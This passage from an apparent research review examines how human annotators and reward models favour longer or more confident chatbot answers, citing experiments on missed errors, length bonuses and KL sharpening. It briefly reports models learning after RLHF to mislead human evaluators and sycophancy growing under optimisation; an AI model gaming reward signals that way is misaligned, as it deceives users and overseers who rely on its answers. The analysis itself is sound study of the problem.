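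Fleckenstein and colleagues chose 45 of these essays, five for each combination of a low, medium or high ETS mark with a short, medium or long text, so that length and quality were unrelated. Then 84 trainee teachers each marked nine essays, one from each combination, on the ETS scale. They gave short essays the highest marks, with an average of 3.11, against 2.78 for medium-length essays and 2.70 for long ones. The drop with length was largest among poor essays, where the average fell from 2.33 to 1.49.

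These trainee markers seem to be biased against length, but only if the ETS marks are a sound measure of quality. Suppose the ETS raters add half a point to long essays. A short essay that deserves 3 and a long essay that deserves 2.5 would then both get a 3, and an unbiased marker would put the short one ahead, as the trainees did. The trainees may therefore dislike length, or they may ignore it while the ETS raters reward it.

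Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that beginners are less biased than trained raters, and conclude that the trainees undervalued length. But they also cite two studies in which experienced raters' marks tracked length slightly more closely than novices' marks did, which weakens their argument. Studies of preference data have the same weakness when they use expert judgments as the standard for detecting bias in other people's judgments. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by building the quality levels into the answers, though they then relied on Claude to produce those levels.

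The trainees' essays were also real essays of different lengths rather than long and short versions of one text. Long essays with low marks are rare, with only 15 among the 1,308 the researchers selected from, and they may have other faults that a teacher would mark down.

### Length as a shortcut

Lawyers may lean towards the longer answer when trainee teachers don't because the answers they compare take more effort to check. The trainees' essays were about 300 words long, and they had 15 minutes to look over all nine before marking any. The median comparison in *JudgmentBench* took 1.92 minutes, so a lawyer spent roughly six minutes on the three comparisons that made up a task, enough to read perhaps 1,500 words at a normal pace. Half of the pairs differed by about 600 words or more, so the three answers together probably ran well beyond that. A lawyer who is skimming can see which answer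 is longer, but not which has the better analysis. Yang and colleagues suggest that the speed of the comparisons may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring longer answers.

Psychologists were already testing how length affects persuasion in the 1980s. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) proposed that people learn from experience that strong cases usually come with longer and more detailed arguments. When people can't evaluate the arguments themselves, they may then apply the rule that "length implies strength".

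Their experiment used something close to a counterfactual pair, a long and a short version of the same arguments. They asked 120 psychology students to list facts they knew about environmental preservation and things they had done about it. A week or two later, each student read an interview in which a biology student gave three arguments against preservation. The long versions averaged about 160 words per argument and the short ones between 71 and 83, but both contained essentially the same information. In a pretest, readers had rated the two versions about equally strong.

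Among the 39 students who had listed the least, the long version moved opinions about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale. Among the 40 who had listed the most, length made almost no difference, and those students responded to the quality of the arguments instead. But the difference between the groups in the effect of length was not statistically significant (p < 0.17). The experiment is therefore better evidence that wordier arguments sway people who know little than that knowledge protects people from being swayed by them.

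On average, students rated the speaker as slightly more expert when he spoke for longer, but they didn't rate his arguments as more valid. The students who had listed the least rated his expertise almost the same for both versions, so a better impression of him doesn't seem to explain why the long version persuaded them.

Other experiments varied the number of arguments instead of the wording. According to Wood and colleagues, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) found that readers who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* similarly summarizes earlier research as showing that more arguments helped when readers had little at stake, while for readers with a lot at stake the effect depended on how good the arguments were. However, that paper's own comparison of nine arguments with three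 found no significant overall effect.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found the opposite pattern. Six arguments persuaded people more than two did if they expected to discuss the topic later, but the number of arguments made no difference to people who didn't. Careful readers may have found more to agree with in six arguments. Each extra argument adds content as well as length, so these experiments are weaker evidence about padding than the one by Wood and colleagues.

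The lawyers' records offer mixed support for the idea that annotators use length as a shortcut. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level answer, which was nearly always the longer one, only 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. This is what one would expect if experts read for content and juniors go by length, but senior lawyers may also just like brevity. However, the lawyers chose the longer answer more often in slower evaluations (70.8%) than in quicker ones (64.9%), the opposite of what one would expect if haste makes people rely on length. This result is inconclusive too, because the longer answer was also the better one, and slower reading could have helped the lawyers recognise that.

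Experiments provide evidence that longer wording can sway readers who know little about a topic, that longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgment, and that reversing the lengths of two chatbot answers changes which one lawyers choose. The idea that annotators rely on length because answers are hard to check is an inference from these results combined. Testing it would require giving annotators padded and unpadded versions of the same answer while varying their time or expertise. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports human judgments of padded answers, and Wu and Aji compare long and short answers, but neither varies how hard the answers are to check.

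The idea that readers take length as a sign of effort is even more speculative, because none of these experiments asked them how hard they thought the writer had worked. A long essay does take effort and skill for a student in a timed exam. But a chatbot can write 3,000 words as easily as 1,000, so a reader who carries the habit over from human writing will give a longer answer credit for extra effort that it didn't require.

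## Experiments on confident wording and missed factual errors

Annotators miss many factual errors in chatbot answers, and they miss more when the answer is worded confidently. Length could have a similar effect, since a longer answer usually makes more claims and an annotator with a few minutes can only check some of them. Annotators would then choose long answers that they would have rejected after a proper check. There is fairly good evidence that confident wording hides errors, but much weaker evidence that length does.

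### Hidden instructions to sound confident or cautious

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. They added hidden instructions to some of the prompts. One was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if the model knew the topic well, and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more were to use very simple or very technical language.

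Annotators recruited online saw the 1,500 answers but not the instructions. One group rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, using their own criteria. A second group marked several kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the language was. Because the instructions might have changed how many mistakes the models made, the researchers also checked 300 of the answers for errors themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

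| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by annotators | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Annotators marked errors in about half as many assertive answers as ordinary ones, while the researchers found errors in slightly more. Annotators marked errors in more cautious answers than ordinary ones, while the researchers found errors in fewer. The annotators' error rate was about a tenth of the researchers' for assertive answers and more than half of it for cautious ones. Annotators marked errors at about the same rate however complex the technical language was.

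The researchers' error rates are based on few answers. The rates are consistent with about 14 errors in 57 assertive answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 6 in 48 cautious ones. Those numbers of answers are roughly what would remain if 300 answers were split five ways and refusals were removed. With samples that small, the true error rate could be from about 15% to 37% for assertive answers and from 6% to 25% for cautious ones. The annotators therefore clearly under-reported errors in assertive answers, but may not have done so in cautious ones. It is also uncertain whether the assertive instruction caused any extra errors.

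Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased. They expected assertiveness to mislead annotators and could tell from the wording which answers were timid, so they may have looked harder for mistakes in the confident ones. But the fall in the rate at which annotators reported errors, from 7.1% to 4.3% to 2.2%, doesn't depend on the researchers' checks. The checks are needed only to rule out the possibility that models told to sound knowledgeable make fewer mistakes. For that explanation to hold, the researchers would have to be wrong about the direction of the difference as well as its size.

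Hosking and colleagues paid annotators £0.60 to mark the errors in a pair of answers. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, annotators were supposed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google and answer several other questions about both answers.

The way the researchers combined the marks also lowered the annotators' measured rate of finding errors. In their first experiment, which had a similar set-up, four people marked each answer and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half an error. If each person independently had a 20% chance of spotting an error, the combined rate would be only about 10%. Individual annotators may therefore have been better at finding errors than the table suggests.

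### What the quality ratings responded to

In that first experiment, Hosking and colleagues also measured how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. They had separate groups of annotators rate 900 answers and mark the errors in them, then fitted a regression that predicted the ratings from the marks. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less.

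The low weight on factual errors could mean that annotators don't much mind them or don't notice them. The people who rated quality had half as much paid time as those who marked errors, and nobody pointed the errors out to them. The people marking errors also seem to have missed most of them, which would make any penalty for inaccuracy look smaller than it was.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated strongly with ratings of quality (0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity). Part of this correlation may come from the question, which asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was. A well-argued answer is persuasive, so good answers would have scored highly on this question even if tone made no difference.

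The hidden instructions provide better evidence of causation. Annotators rated assertive answers slightly higher in quality than ordinary ones and rated cautious answers lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made some of the remaining answers less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, so a low rating for that answer was probably not a reaction to its cautious tone.

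As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also marked more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an opinion of an answer early and then judge its details accordingly. This would help explain the results for tone, since a confident answer makes a better first impression than a hesitant one.

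If general impressions hide errors, a checklist might help by making annotators look for them. The group that marked errors then gave each answer an overall rating, and these ratings followed the error marks more closely than the other group's ratings did. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, meaning that being asked about particular errors made people give them more weight.

The checklist group's ratings could also match its error marks more closely because the same people made both. Someone who dislikes an answer may mark more errors in it and rate it lower, even without priming. Comparing the group's ratings with other people's error marks would distinguish this explanation from priming. Either way, a checklist can only give more weight to the errors that annotators find, and the people who reported 2.2% for assertive answers were using one.

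Length had a more limited effect on quality. Ratings rose with the number of words until repetition became a problem, and then fell. Hosking and colleagues did not vary length deliberately, so the rise may reflect fuller content.

Annotators did not always notice repetition, though. The researchers found it in 10.5% of assertive answers and 15.2% of technical ones, while annotators reported it in 1.2% and 3.2%. For ordinary answers the figures were much closer, at 5.1% and 3.2%. Each percentage again represents only a handful of answers, but they suggest that readers who dislike padding may still miss it in confident or technical prose.

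### Planted errors in long and short answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied both the length and the accuracy of answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, and edited the results by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Some answers were correct, while others had one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones. Two further types had spelling or grammar mistakes but no factual errors. Each type had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

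For each question, Wu and Aji then paired each type of answer with every other, in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. They recruited 377 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty "experts", meaning people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the comparisons and spent about two minutes on each. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 served as LLM judges.

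The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess. They use the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, so that a lead of d points corresponds to this expected win rate, with ties counting as half a win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Judge | Correct, 100 words | Correct, 50 words | Several minor errors, 100 words | Several major errors, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 1091 | 970 | 1032 | 1025 |
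| Experts | 1162 | 1029 | 1024 | 892 |
| GPT-4 | 1482 | 1096 | 1206 | 861 |
| Claude-1 | 1320 | 1052 | 1182 | 979 |

Among the crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by only 66. These ratings imply that the workers would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one about 58% of the time. Among the experts, major errors lowered the rating about twice as much as halving the length did, which implies that they would choose the long answer with major errors 31% of the time. The experts rated a long answer with several minor errors about the same as a short correct one.

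Some of the major errors were obvious without looking anything up. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and the practice of "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Workers who missed such errors were probably not reading carefully, and their choices agreed only slightly with the experts' (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.08). Careless or random choices pull all the ratings towards 1000, so they can't explain why ratings still differed by length when they mostly didn't differ by accuracy. However, workers who hardly read the answers can still see which one is longer.

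The LLM judges preferred the long answer with several minor errors to the short correct one by more than 100 points. GPT-4's written reasons show that it sometimes detected major errors in an answer and still preferred it, because it gave more weight to the extra material. Wu and Aji's instructions listed level of detail as a criterion, so every judge could be expected to show some preference for the longer answers. A 50-word answer to a question about coping with stress is also likely to leave out useful things.

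In a second round, Wu and Aji asked judges to compare accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, crowd workers put the long correct answer 93 points ahead of the short one, and experts put it 140 points ahead, equivalent to winning about 69% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was only 42 points. Neither answer contained factual errors and the form allowed ties, so the two should have tied if judges had kept accuracy separate from helpfulness and language.

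The expert ratings are less reliable than the others because they come from so few comparisons. Still, both groups of people seem to have treated length as a sign of accuracy, even when asked about accuracy alone. A short answer might seem less accurate because it omits a qualification, but that should rarely determine which answer people judge more accurate when neither contains factual errors.

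### Errors in code and in more recent chatbots

Programmers might catch more errors because they can run an answer's code as well as read its explanation. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) compared answers to 517 programming questions from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, with the human answers that users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, had accepted. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and called 77% verbose.

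The researchers called an answer verbose if it contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary information. The most common fault was repeating part of the question or of the answer itself. ChatGPT's answers were only about a quarter longer than the human answers on average, at 266 tokens against 214. The human answers varied far more in length, so many of them must have been longer than ChatGPT's.

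Kabir and colleagues then gave 12 programmers, mostly students, 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT and human answers to as many of eight questions as they could. They completed five on average. They could search the web and run the code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or give it to ChatGPT. They still failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time.

Even so, the programmers preferred the human answers about 65% of the time. They rated these more correct, more concise and more useful, but their ratings of comprehensiveness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of answer. Ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. People who care about accuracy and have the tools to test it can evidently resist much, but not all, of the appeal of a fluent answer.

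Of the ChatGPT answers that the programmers preferred, 77% were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so a programmer who picked its answers at random would have picked wrong ones about 63% of the time. With 12 people and eight questions, the difference isn't strong evidence that wrong answers were especially attractive.

The interviews are more informative about why people missed errors. Seven participants said that logical, insightful explanations and comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions had made wrong answers seem right. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it. People often have limited insight into their own judgments, so participants could also be wrong that comprehensiveness misled them.

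ChatGPT's answers also used more confident language and fewer tentative words than human answers, and the researchers noticed phrases such as "this will certainly fix it". Length, completeness and tone varied together, so the study can't show which of them made readers miss the errors.

Current systems make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions than GPT-3.5 did, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs. Annotators may therefore have fewer errors to miss, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) offers some qualitative evidence from newer chatbots, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Three of the researchers judged the answers in three rounds, and two others analysed the judgments.

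Long answers and large numbers of references impressed these evaluators, even when the references were irrelevant or did not exist. They also complained that some complete answers were too brief. For one prompt about the rights of bus passengers, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat, a chatbot made by the French company Mistral, wrote 386. The analysts judged that Gemini's answer was not better in proportion to its extra length, but the evaluators did not always object to its weak references.

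In the last round, the prompts asked about things that did not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the area. None of the three evaluators reported this speculative list. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that dense answers hid errors and contradictions, but they didn't compare dense and brief versions of the same answer. In addition, the evaluators were communication researchers who knew what the project was about, and the analysts had to decide for themselves what counted as a missed error.

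The evaluators often confused criteria, for example by judging an answer's correctness by its depth. Similarly, the experts in Wu and Aji's study rated the longer of two error-free answers as more accurate. The two studies used different chatbots and methods, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing.

A more recent experiment with a different task suggests otherwise. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gave people explanations in four conditions as they made decisions about cases from two datasets. It found no evidence that the kind of explanation substantially changed how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the dataset made more difference. Persuasive writing may matter less when people are deciding about a case than when they are looking for mistakes in the text itself.

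### Whether longer answers hide more errors

A hypothetical example illustrates the argument from limited time. An annotator has two minutes for each answer and needs 30 seconds to check a claim, so they can check at most four claims per answer. Each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and checking it always reveals whether it is.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 15 |
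| Share of claims checked | 80% | 27% |
| Chance that the answer contains an error | 23% | 54% |
| Chance that the annotator finds an error | 19% | 19% |

The annotator finds errors in the long answer as often as in the short one, although the long one is more than twice as likely to contain an error. In about two thirds of such pairs, the annotator finds nothing wrong with either answer and has to choose on other grounds, probably including how much each one covers. The long answer still has a 43% chance of containing an error in something the annotator didn't check, compared with 5% for the short one. The annotator doesn't dislike short answers and may value accuracy above everything else.

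Hosking and colleagues' results only partly fit this. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which the researchers think is why they found fewer errors in them. If annotators made a fixed number of checks, they should have reported the same number of errors as before or fewer, but they reported more (7.1% instead of 4.3%). Hesitant wording must have made them more suspicious or better at finding errors, which length alone wouldn't do.

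Annotators also marked factual errors at a higher rate in the shortest and longest answers, whereas the hypothetical annotator would report the same rate for any answer with at least four claims. Real annotators may spend more time on longer answers. They may also mark errors in very long answers because repetition has already given them a bad impression.

Wu and Aji's planted errors provide another test of the argument from limited time. If it is right, three errors should be easier to find in 50 words than in 100, so they should lower the short answer's score more. Instead, several major errors lowered the score of a short answer by 33 points and a long one by 66 among crowd workers, and by 197 and 270 among experts. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because even 100 words can be read in well under a minute and many of the major errors could be spotted without checking.

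It is also unclear whether giving annotators more time would help much. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found almost no correlation (0.099) between the time people took to check claims and their accuracy. People usually spend longer on harder claims, which would hide some of the benefit of the extra time. A fairer test would assign the checking time at random. The participants were also overconfident when they were wrong, so annotators who have missed an error may see no reason to keep looking.

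Length can also make readers trust an answer more even when they have time to check it. Steyvers and colleagues varied confident wording and length separately, using all nine combinations of three levels of each. Both affected how likely participants thought an answer was to be right, so the effect of length isn't just due to longer answers sounding more confident. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the claims, so running out of time probably doesn't explain the effect.

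When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of answers to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording is therefore misleading only when the model's internal confidence doesn't justify it, as happened under Hosking and colleagues' hidden instruction. Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

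Some researchers now try to separate confidence from length when they test LLM judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines assertiveness bias as favouring confident answers over hedged ones, and measures it only on pairs in which the rejected answer is at most twice as long as the chosen one. This limit excludes extreme differences in length, but length could still affect the results. Wu and Aji's judges strongly preferred long answers to short ones half their length.

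Errors that annotators miss carry over into training because the label on a preference pair records only which answer the annotator chose. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people with three to ten minutes per answer approved more wrong answers from models after RLHF, although the models had barely become more accurate. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers annotators rated equally good. They call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

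## Why a small lean in the labels can grow during training: theory

A slight preference for longer answers in human labels can become a strong one in a chatbot even if nobody makes a mistake. If longer answers tend to be better in ways a reward model can't detect, the model can reward length instead. Length is also much easier to learn than accuracy, so a reward model may learn it sooner and better. Optimising the chatbot against the reward model can then make it choose longer answers almost every time, even if they score only slightly higher.

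### Length as a stand-in for quality

Suppose annotators ignore length and always choose the better answer, and the longer answer is better in 60 of every 100 pairs. A reward model whose scores depend only on length can't tell which 40 pairs are the exceptions. The best it can do is predict a 60% chance for the longer answer every time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that takes a score difference of:

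ln(60/40) = 0.41

The annotators have no length bias, but the model gives every longer answer a bonus of 0.41 points, even when the extra text is padding. It predicts that 60% of people would choose a padded copy over the original, but these annotators would choose it at most half the time.

Real reward models can detect quality to some extent, but that doesn't remove the length bonus. Suppose a model also identifies the better answer in 80% of pairs, regardless of which answer is longer. The best-fitting scores then add ln(80/20), or 1.39 points, for seeming better and still add 0.41 for being longer. The answer that seems better always scores higher, but when two answers seem equally good, such as an original and its padded copy, the longer one scores higher. If the model were right about quality only 55% of the time, seeming better would add only 0.20 points, and the longer answer would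 always score higher.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that labels can't show how much of a preference shared by all annotators is bias. This holds for any feature of an answer, including length. In their model, each annotator chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula but adds a personal bonus for the feature. If the feature's true value rises by some amount and every annotator's bonus falls by the same amount, all the predicted choices stay the same. Labels can still show that one annotator favours length more than another, provided the two are linked by comparisons in common.

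The proof assumes that an annotator's bonus is the same on every prompt, but letting it vary would only make the problem harder. Separating bias from quality requires knowledge from outside the labels, such as knowing that some added text is padding.

### How optimisation sharpens a small lead

A policy can favour length more than people do even if the reward model reproduces human choices exactly. Training with a KL penalty has an ideal solution, the KL-regularised optimum:

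π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(r(answer)/λ)

Here π₀ is an answer's probability at the start, π is its probability after training, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The formula follows from the penalty, λ × log(π/π₀), that training subtracts from each answer's score r. If one answer had a higher score after the penalty than another, the policy could raise its average score after the penalty by writing that answer more often, which would also increase that answer's penalty. At the optimum no such gain is possible, so all answers have the same score after the penalty. This means log(π/π₀) must equal r/λ plus a constant.

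The odds of writing the longer of two answers are therefore multiplied by e^(score difference/λ). In one dataset that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer-answer rate was 55.7%, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(55.7/44.3), or 0.229. If both answers are equally likely at the start, the optimum depends on λ as follows. Singhal and colleagues used the two smaller values of λ in training.

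| λ | Score difference divided by λ | Chance that the policy writes the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.229 | 55.7% |
| 0.12 | 1.91 | 87% |
| 0.04 | 5.72 | 99.7% |

With λ at 1, the policy writes each answer as often as people would choose it. As λ shrinks, it increasingly writes only the answer that the majority prefers. With λ at 0.04, the bonus of 0.41 from the earlier example would make a padded answer about 25,000 times as likely as an unpadded one that was equally likely before training.

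Values of λ are comparable only if the scores are on the same scale, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Real training may not reach the optimum, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and a network can't adjust the probability of each answer separately. But falling short of the optimum doesn't always make the result milder. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a policy can't reach the optimum, a weak penalty tends to make it collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. That analysis covers only rewards that mark answers as valid or invalid, so it applies to length only by analogy.

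The calculation also assumes that the longer answer has the same 0.229 lead in every pair. Sharpening exaggerates a preference for length only when the reward model gives length a consistent bonus. Suppose instead that the longer answer is clearly better on 55.7% of prompts and clearly worse on the rest, and that the reward model always scores the better answer higher. A policy trained with a small λ would then write the better answer each time, so it would write the longer one on only 55.7% of prompts.

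### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case in which a policy almost entirely ignores a minority's preferences "preference collapse". With no KL penalty, the policy always produces the majority's preferred answer, even if only 51% of people prefer it. With a KL penalty weight (λ) of 0.1, an answer that 70% of people prefer ends up with a probability above 99%.

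The starting model can also distort the result, even when λ is 1 and the reward model is perfect. If the starting model writes the longer answer 20% of the time and 55.7% of people prefer it, the optimal model writes it only 24% of the time. With λ at 0.04, sharpening outweighs the starting model's influence, and the optimum rises to 98.7%.

These results assume that the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices and that training reaches the optimum. The formulas apply to length without changes, but the experiment Xiao and colleagues offer as evidence of collapse is less relevant. They sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and found that one was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks roughly exponentially with length.

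Any particular long answer is therefore very improbable, but there are vastly more possible long answers than short ones. So a model can write long answers half the time even if each is far less likely than a typical short one. The average length of its answers depends on the total probability of all the long ones, which may be far from both 0 and 1.

Removing the sharpening doesn't necessarily make answers shorter. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal policy writes answers in proportion to people's preferences. In tests with λ at 0.1, this brought Llama-2-7B closer to the reward model's preferences, but its answers averaged 207 to 256 tokens, compared with 131 under the ordinary penalty. The new term favours improbable answers, and long answers are improbable, which may explain the increase.

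### From sycophancy to length

Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for how much optimisation changes any measurable behaviour. They used it to study sycophancy, but the proof covers any quantity with an upper and lower limit, and length has both because developers cap it. For length, the formula is:

change in average length = Cov(length, e^(r/λ)) / average of e^(r/λ)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. It and the average are taken over the starting model's answers to one prompt. When the penalty is strong, the formula simplifies to roughly:

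reward–length correlation × spread of lengths × spread of scores / λ

If the correlation is 0.3, the spreads (standard deviations) are 50 words in length and 0.5 points in score, and λ is 1, answers grow by about 7.5 words. A high reward–length correlation therefore doesn't imply much growth if the starting model's answers barely differ in length or score.

Under a strong penalty, the change in length depends on whether long answers score higher on average, while under a weak one it depends mainly on the best-scoring answers. Suppose all short answers score 0. Nine in ten long answers are fluent and beat the short ones 60% of the time, so they score 0.41. The other tenth are garbled and lose 99% of the time, so they score −4.60. The longer-answer rate is 54%, but long answers score 0.09 points lower on average, and a very strong penalty would make the policy write them slightly less often.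 With λ at 0.12, a policy that starts by writing long and short answers equally often ends up writing long ones 96% of the time, because it avoids the garbled answers and concentrates on the fluent ones. Annotators' dislike of some bad long answers, as in the Chinese and Indian data, therefore does little to prevent longer output.

To connect the labels to the scores, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited labels and a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores. These assumptions exclude models that can't detect quality or haven't finished learning. They also prove a weaker result for an imperfect fit, but the fit must still be close. If all choice rates are between 10% and 90%, an average lean equivalent to 0.229 points is certain to survive in the scores only if the model's predicted rates are within about two percentage points of the real ones on average.

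Shapira and colleagues tested the theory by having a model write N answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N). Increasing N made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model scored agreeing with a false belief higher than correcting it, and less common on the other prompts.

Best-of-N can amplify even a tiny bonus for length, because only the order of the scores matters. If half of a model's answers are long and long ones always score slightly higher, the best of four is long unless all four are short. The best answer is therefore long 94% of the time, whether the bonus is 0.229 points or 0.001.

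Ferrara and colleagues planted a bias to test whether training would amplify it. They added signatures to answers and had 60 simulated annotators vote with known preferences between groups of names. In pairs that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans, the favoured group won about 67% of votes. They then trained a small language model on these votes with DPO, which has the same ideal solution as training with a reward model and a KL penalty. The model used the favoured names 52% of the time before training and 99% of the time afterwards.

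The results were less clear with real annotators. In MultiPref, a public dataset labelled by 227 people, answers at least 1.5 times as long as their rivals won about 73% of the time, and so did answers with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. After DPO, the same small model's answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens, but the share with formatting rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the noise. Some of the apparent preference for formatting may have been a preference for length, since formatted answers tend to be longer and the researchers adjusted for length when they measured formatting. Even so, the strength of a preference in the labels was a poor predictor of how much the behaviour changed.

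### Length as a shortcut for the reward model

In shortcut learning, a model relies on an easily detected feature that predicts the labels fairly well, at the expense of what the labels are meant to measure. Length is a natural shortcut for a reward model because any model that processes a whole answer has access to its length, while finding a factual error requires knowledge of the subject.

A simplified case shows how a model can learn length first even if annotators care far more about accuracy. Suppose the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. In 5% of pairs, exactly one answer contains a factual error, and annotators reject that answer 90% of the time. A fully trained model would add 0.229 points for being longer and 2.20 for being correct. Both bonuses start at zero, and each training step changes them in proportion to how far the model's predictions are from the actual choices, averaged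 over all pairs. On the first step, the changes are proportional to:

length: 0.557 − 0.5 = 0.057

correctness: 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.020

The length bonus grows almost three times as fast as the correctness bonus because length differs in every pair, while an error matters in only one pair in 20. After ten steps with a step size of 1, the length bonus is 0.22, or 94% of its final value, and the correctness bonus is 0.19, or 9% of its final value. At that point, a long answer with an error scores higher than a short correct one, although annotators would choose the correct one about 88% of the time.

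The imbalance is worse when annotators miss errors. If they rejected the incorrect answer only 60% of the time, the length bonus would at first grow 11 times as fast as the correctness bonus.

Enough training would fix the problem in this example, but developers often stop training early, as Xiao and colleagues did, to keep the reward model from memorising its training pairs. The example also gives the model a direct signal of whether an answer is correct. A real model has to learn to detect correctness from the text, which probably slows learning further.

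Singhal and colleagues found a pattern consistent with shortcut learning. Over several passes through the training data, they recorded the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers in each pair. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model confidently got right, and the shorter one in pairs it confidently got wrong.

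However, a model that rewards length because it can't detect quality would show the same pattern. The researchers also left out the first pass because it was noisy, so their results can't show whether the model learned length first.

### What each explanation predicts

If the reward model uses length as a proxy for quality it can't detect, it should agree with people on ordinary pairs but favour padded copies of answers more than people do. Adding enough human judgments of padded copies to the training data should shrink the bonus for length, because length would no longer predict which answer is better. More judgments of ordinary pairs should make little difference.

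If sharpening is responsible, the reward model should match people on padded copies too, and only the policy should favour length more than people do. Raising λ from 0.04 to 0.12 should shrink that excess, cutting the log-odds of a long answer to a third, from 5.72 to 1.91 for two answers that start out equally likely.

Shortcut learning predicts that the reward model will differ from people most when length and accuracy conflict, as when a long answer contains an error and a short one doesn't. The difference should shrink if annotators catch more errors, or if the model trains further on the same pairs, at least until it starts to memorise them. Balancing the labels by length would remove the overall advantage of learning to use length. The model could still learn to use it on particular kinds of prompt, if annotators usually prefer the longer answer on some kinds and the shorter answer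 on others.

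## Reward models and human annotators judging the same pairs

Reward models can favour longer answers when people judging the same pairs don't. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models on short and long versions of the same answers. The reward models scored the long version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. On maths problems, however, some newer reward models give correct answers lower scores when they are wordy.

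### Rewriting each answer twice

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. They told it to lengthen each answer without changing anything else, then to shorten the longer version, again without changing anything else. People and reward models compared the two rewrites, not the original answer.

The researchers use a second rewrite because GPT-4o changes more than length when it rewrites a text. It may also tidy the grammar or swap in phrases it uses often. If they had compared the longer version with the original, a preference for the longer one could have been due to these other edits. Comparing two rewrites should mostly cancel out the effects of GPT-4o's editing.

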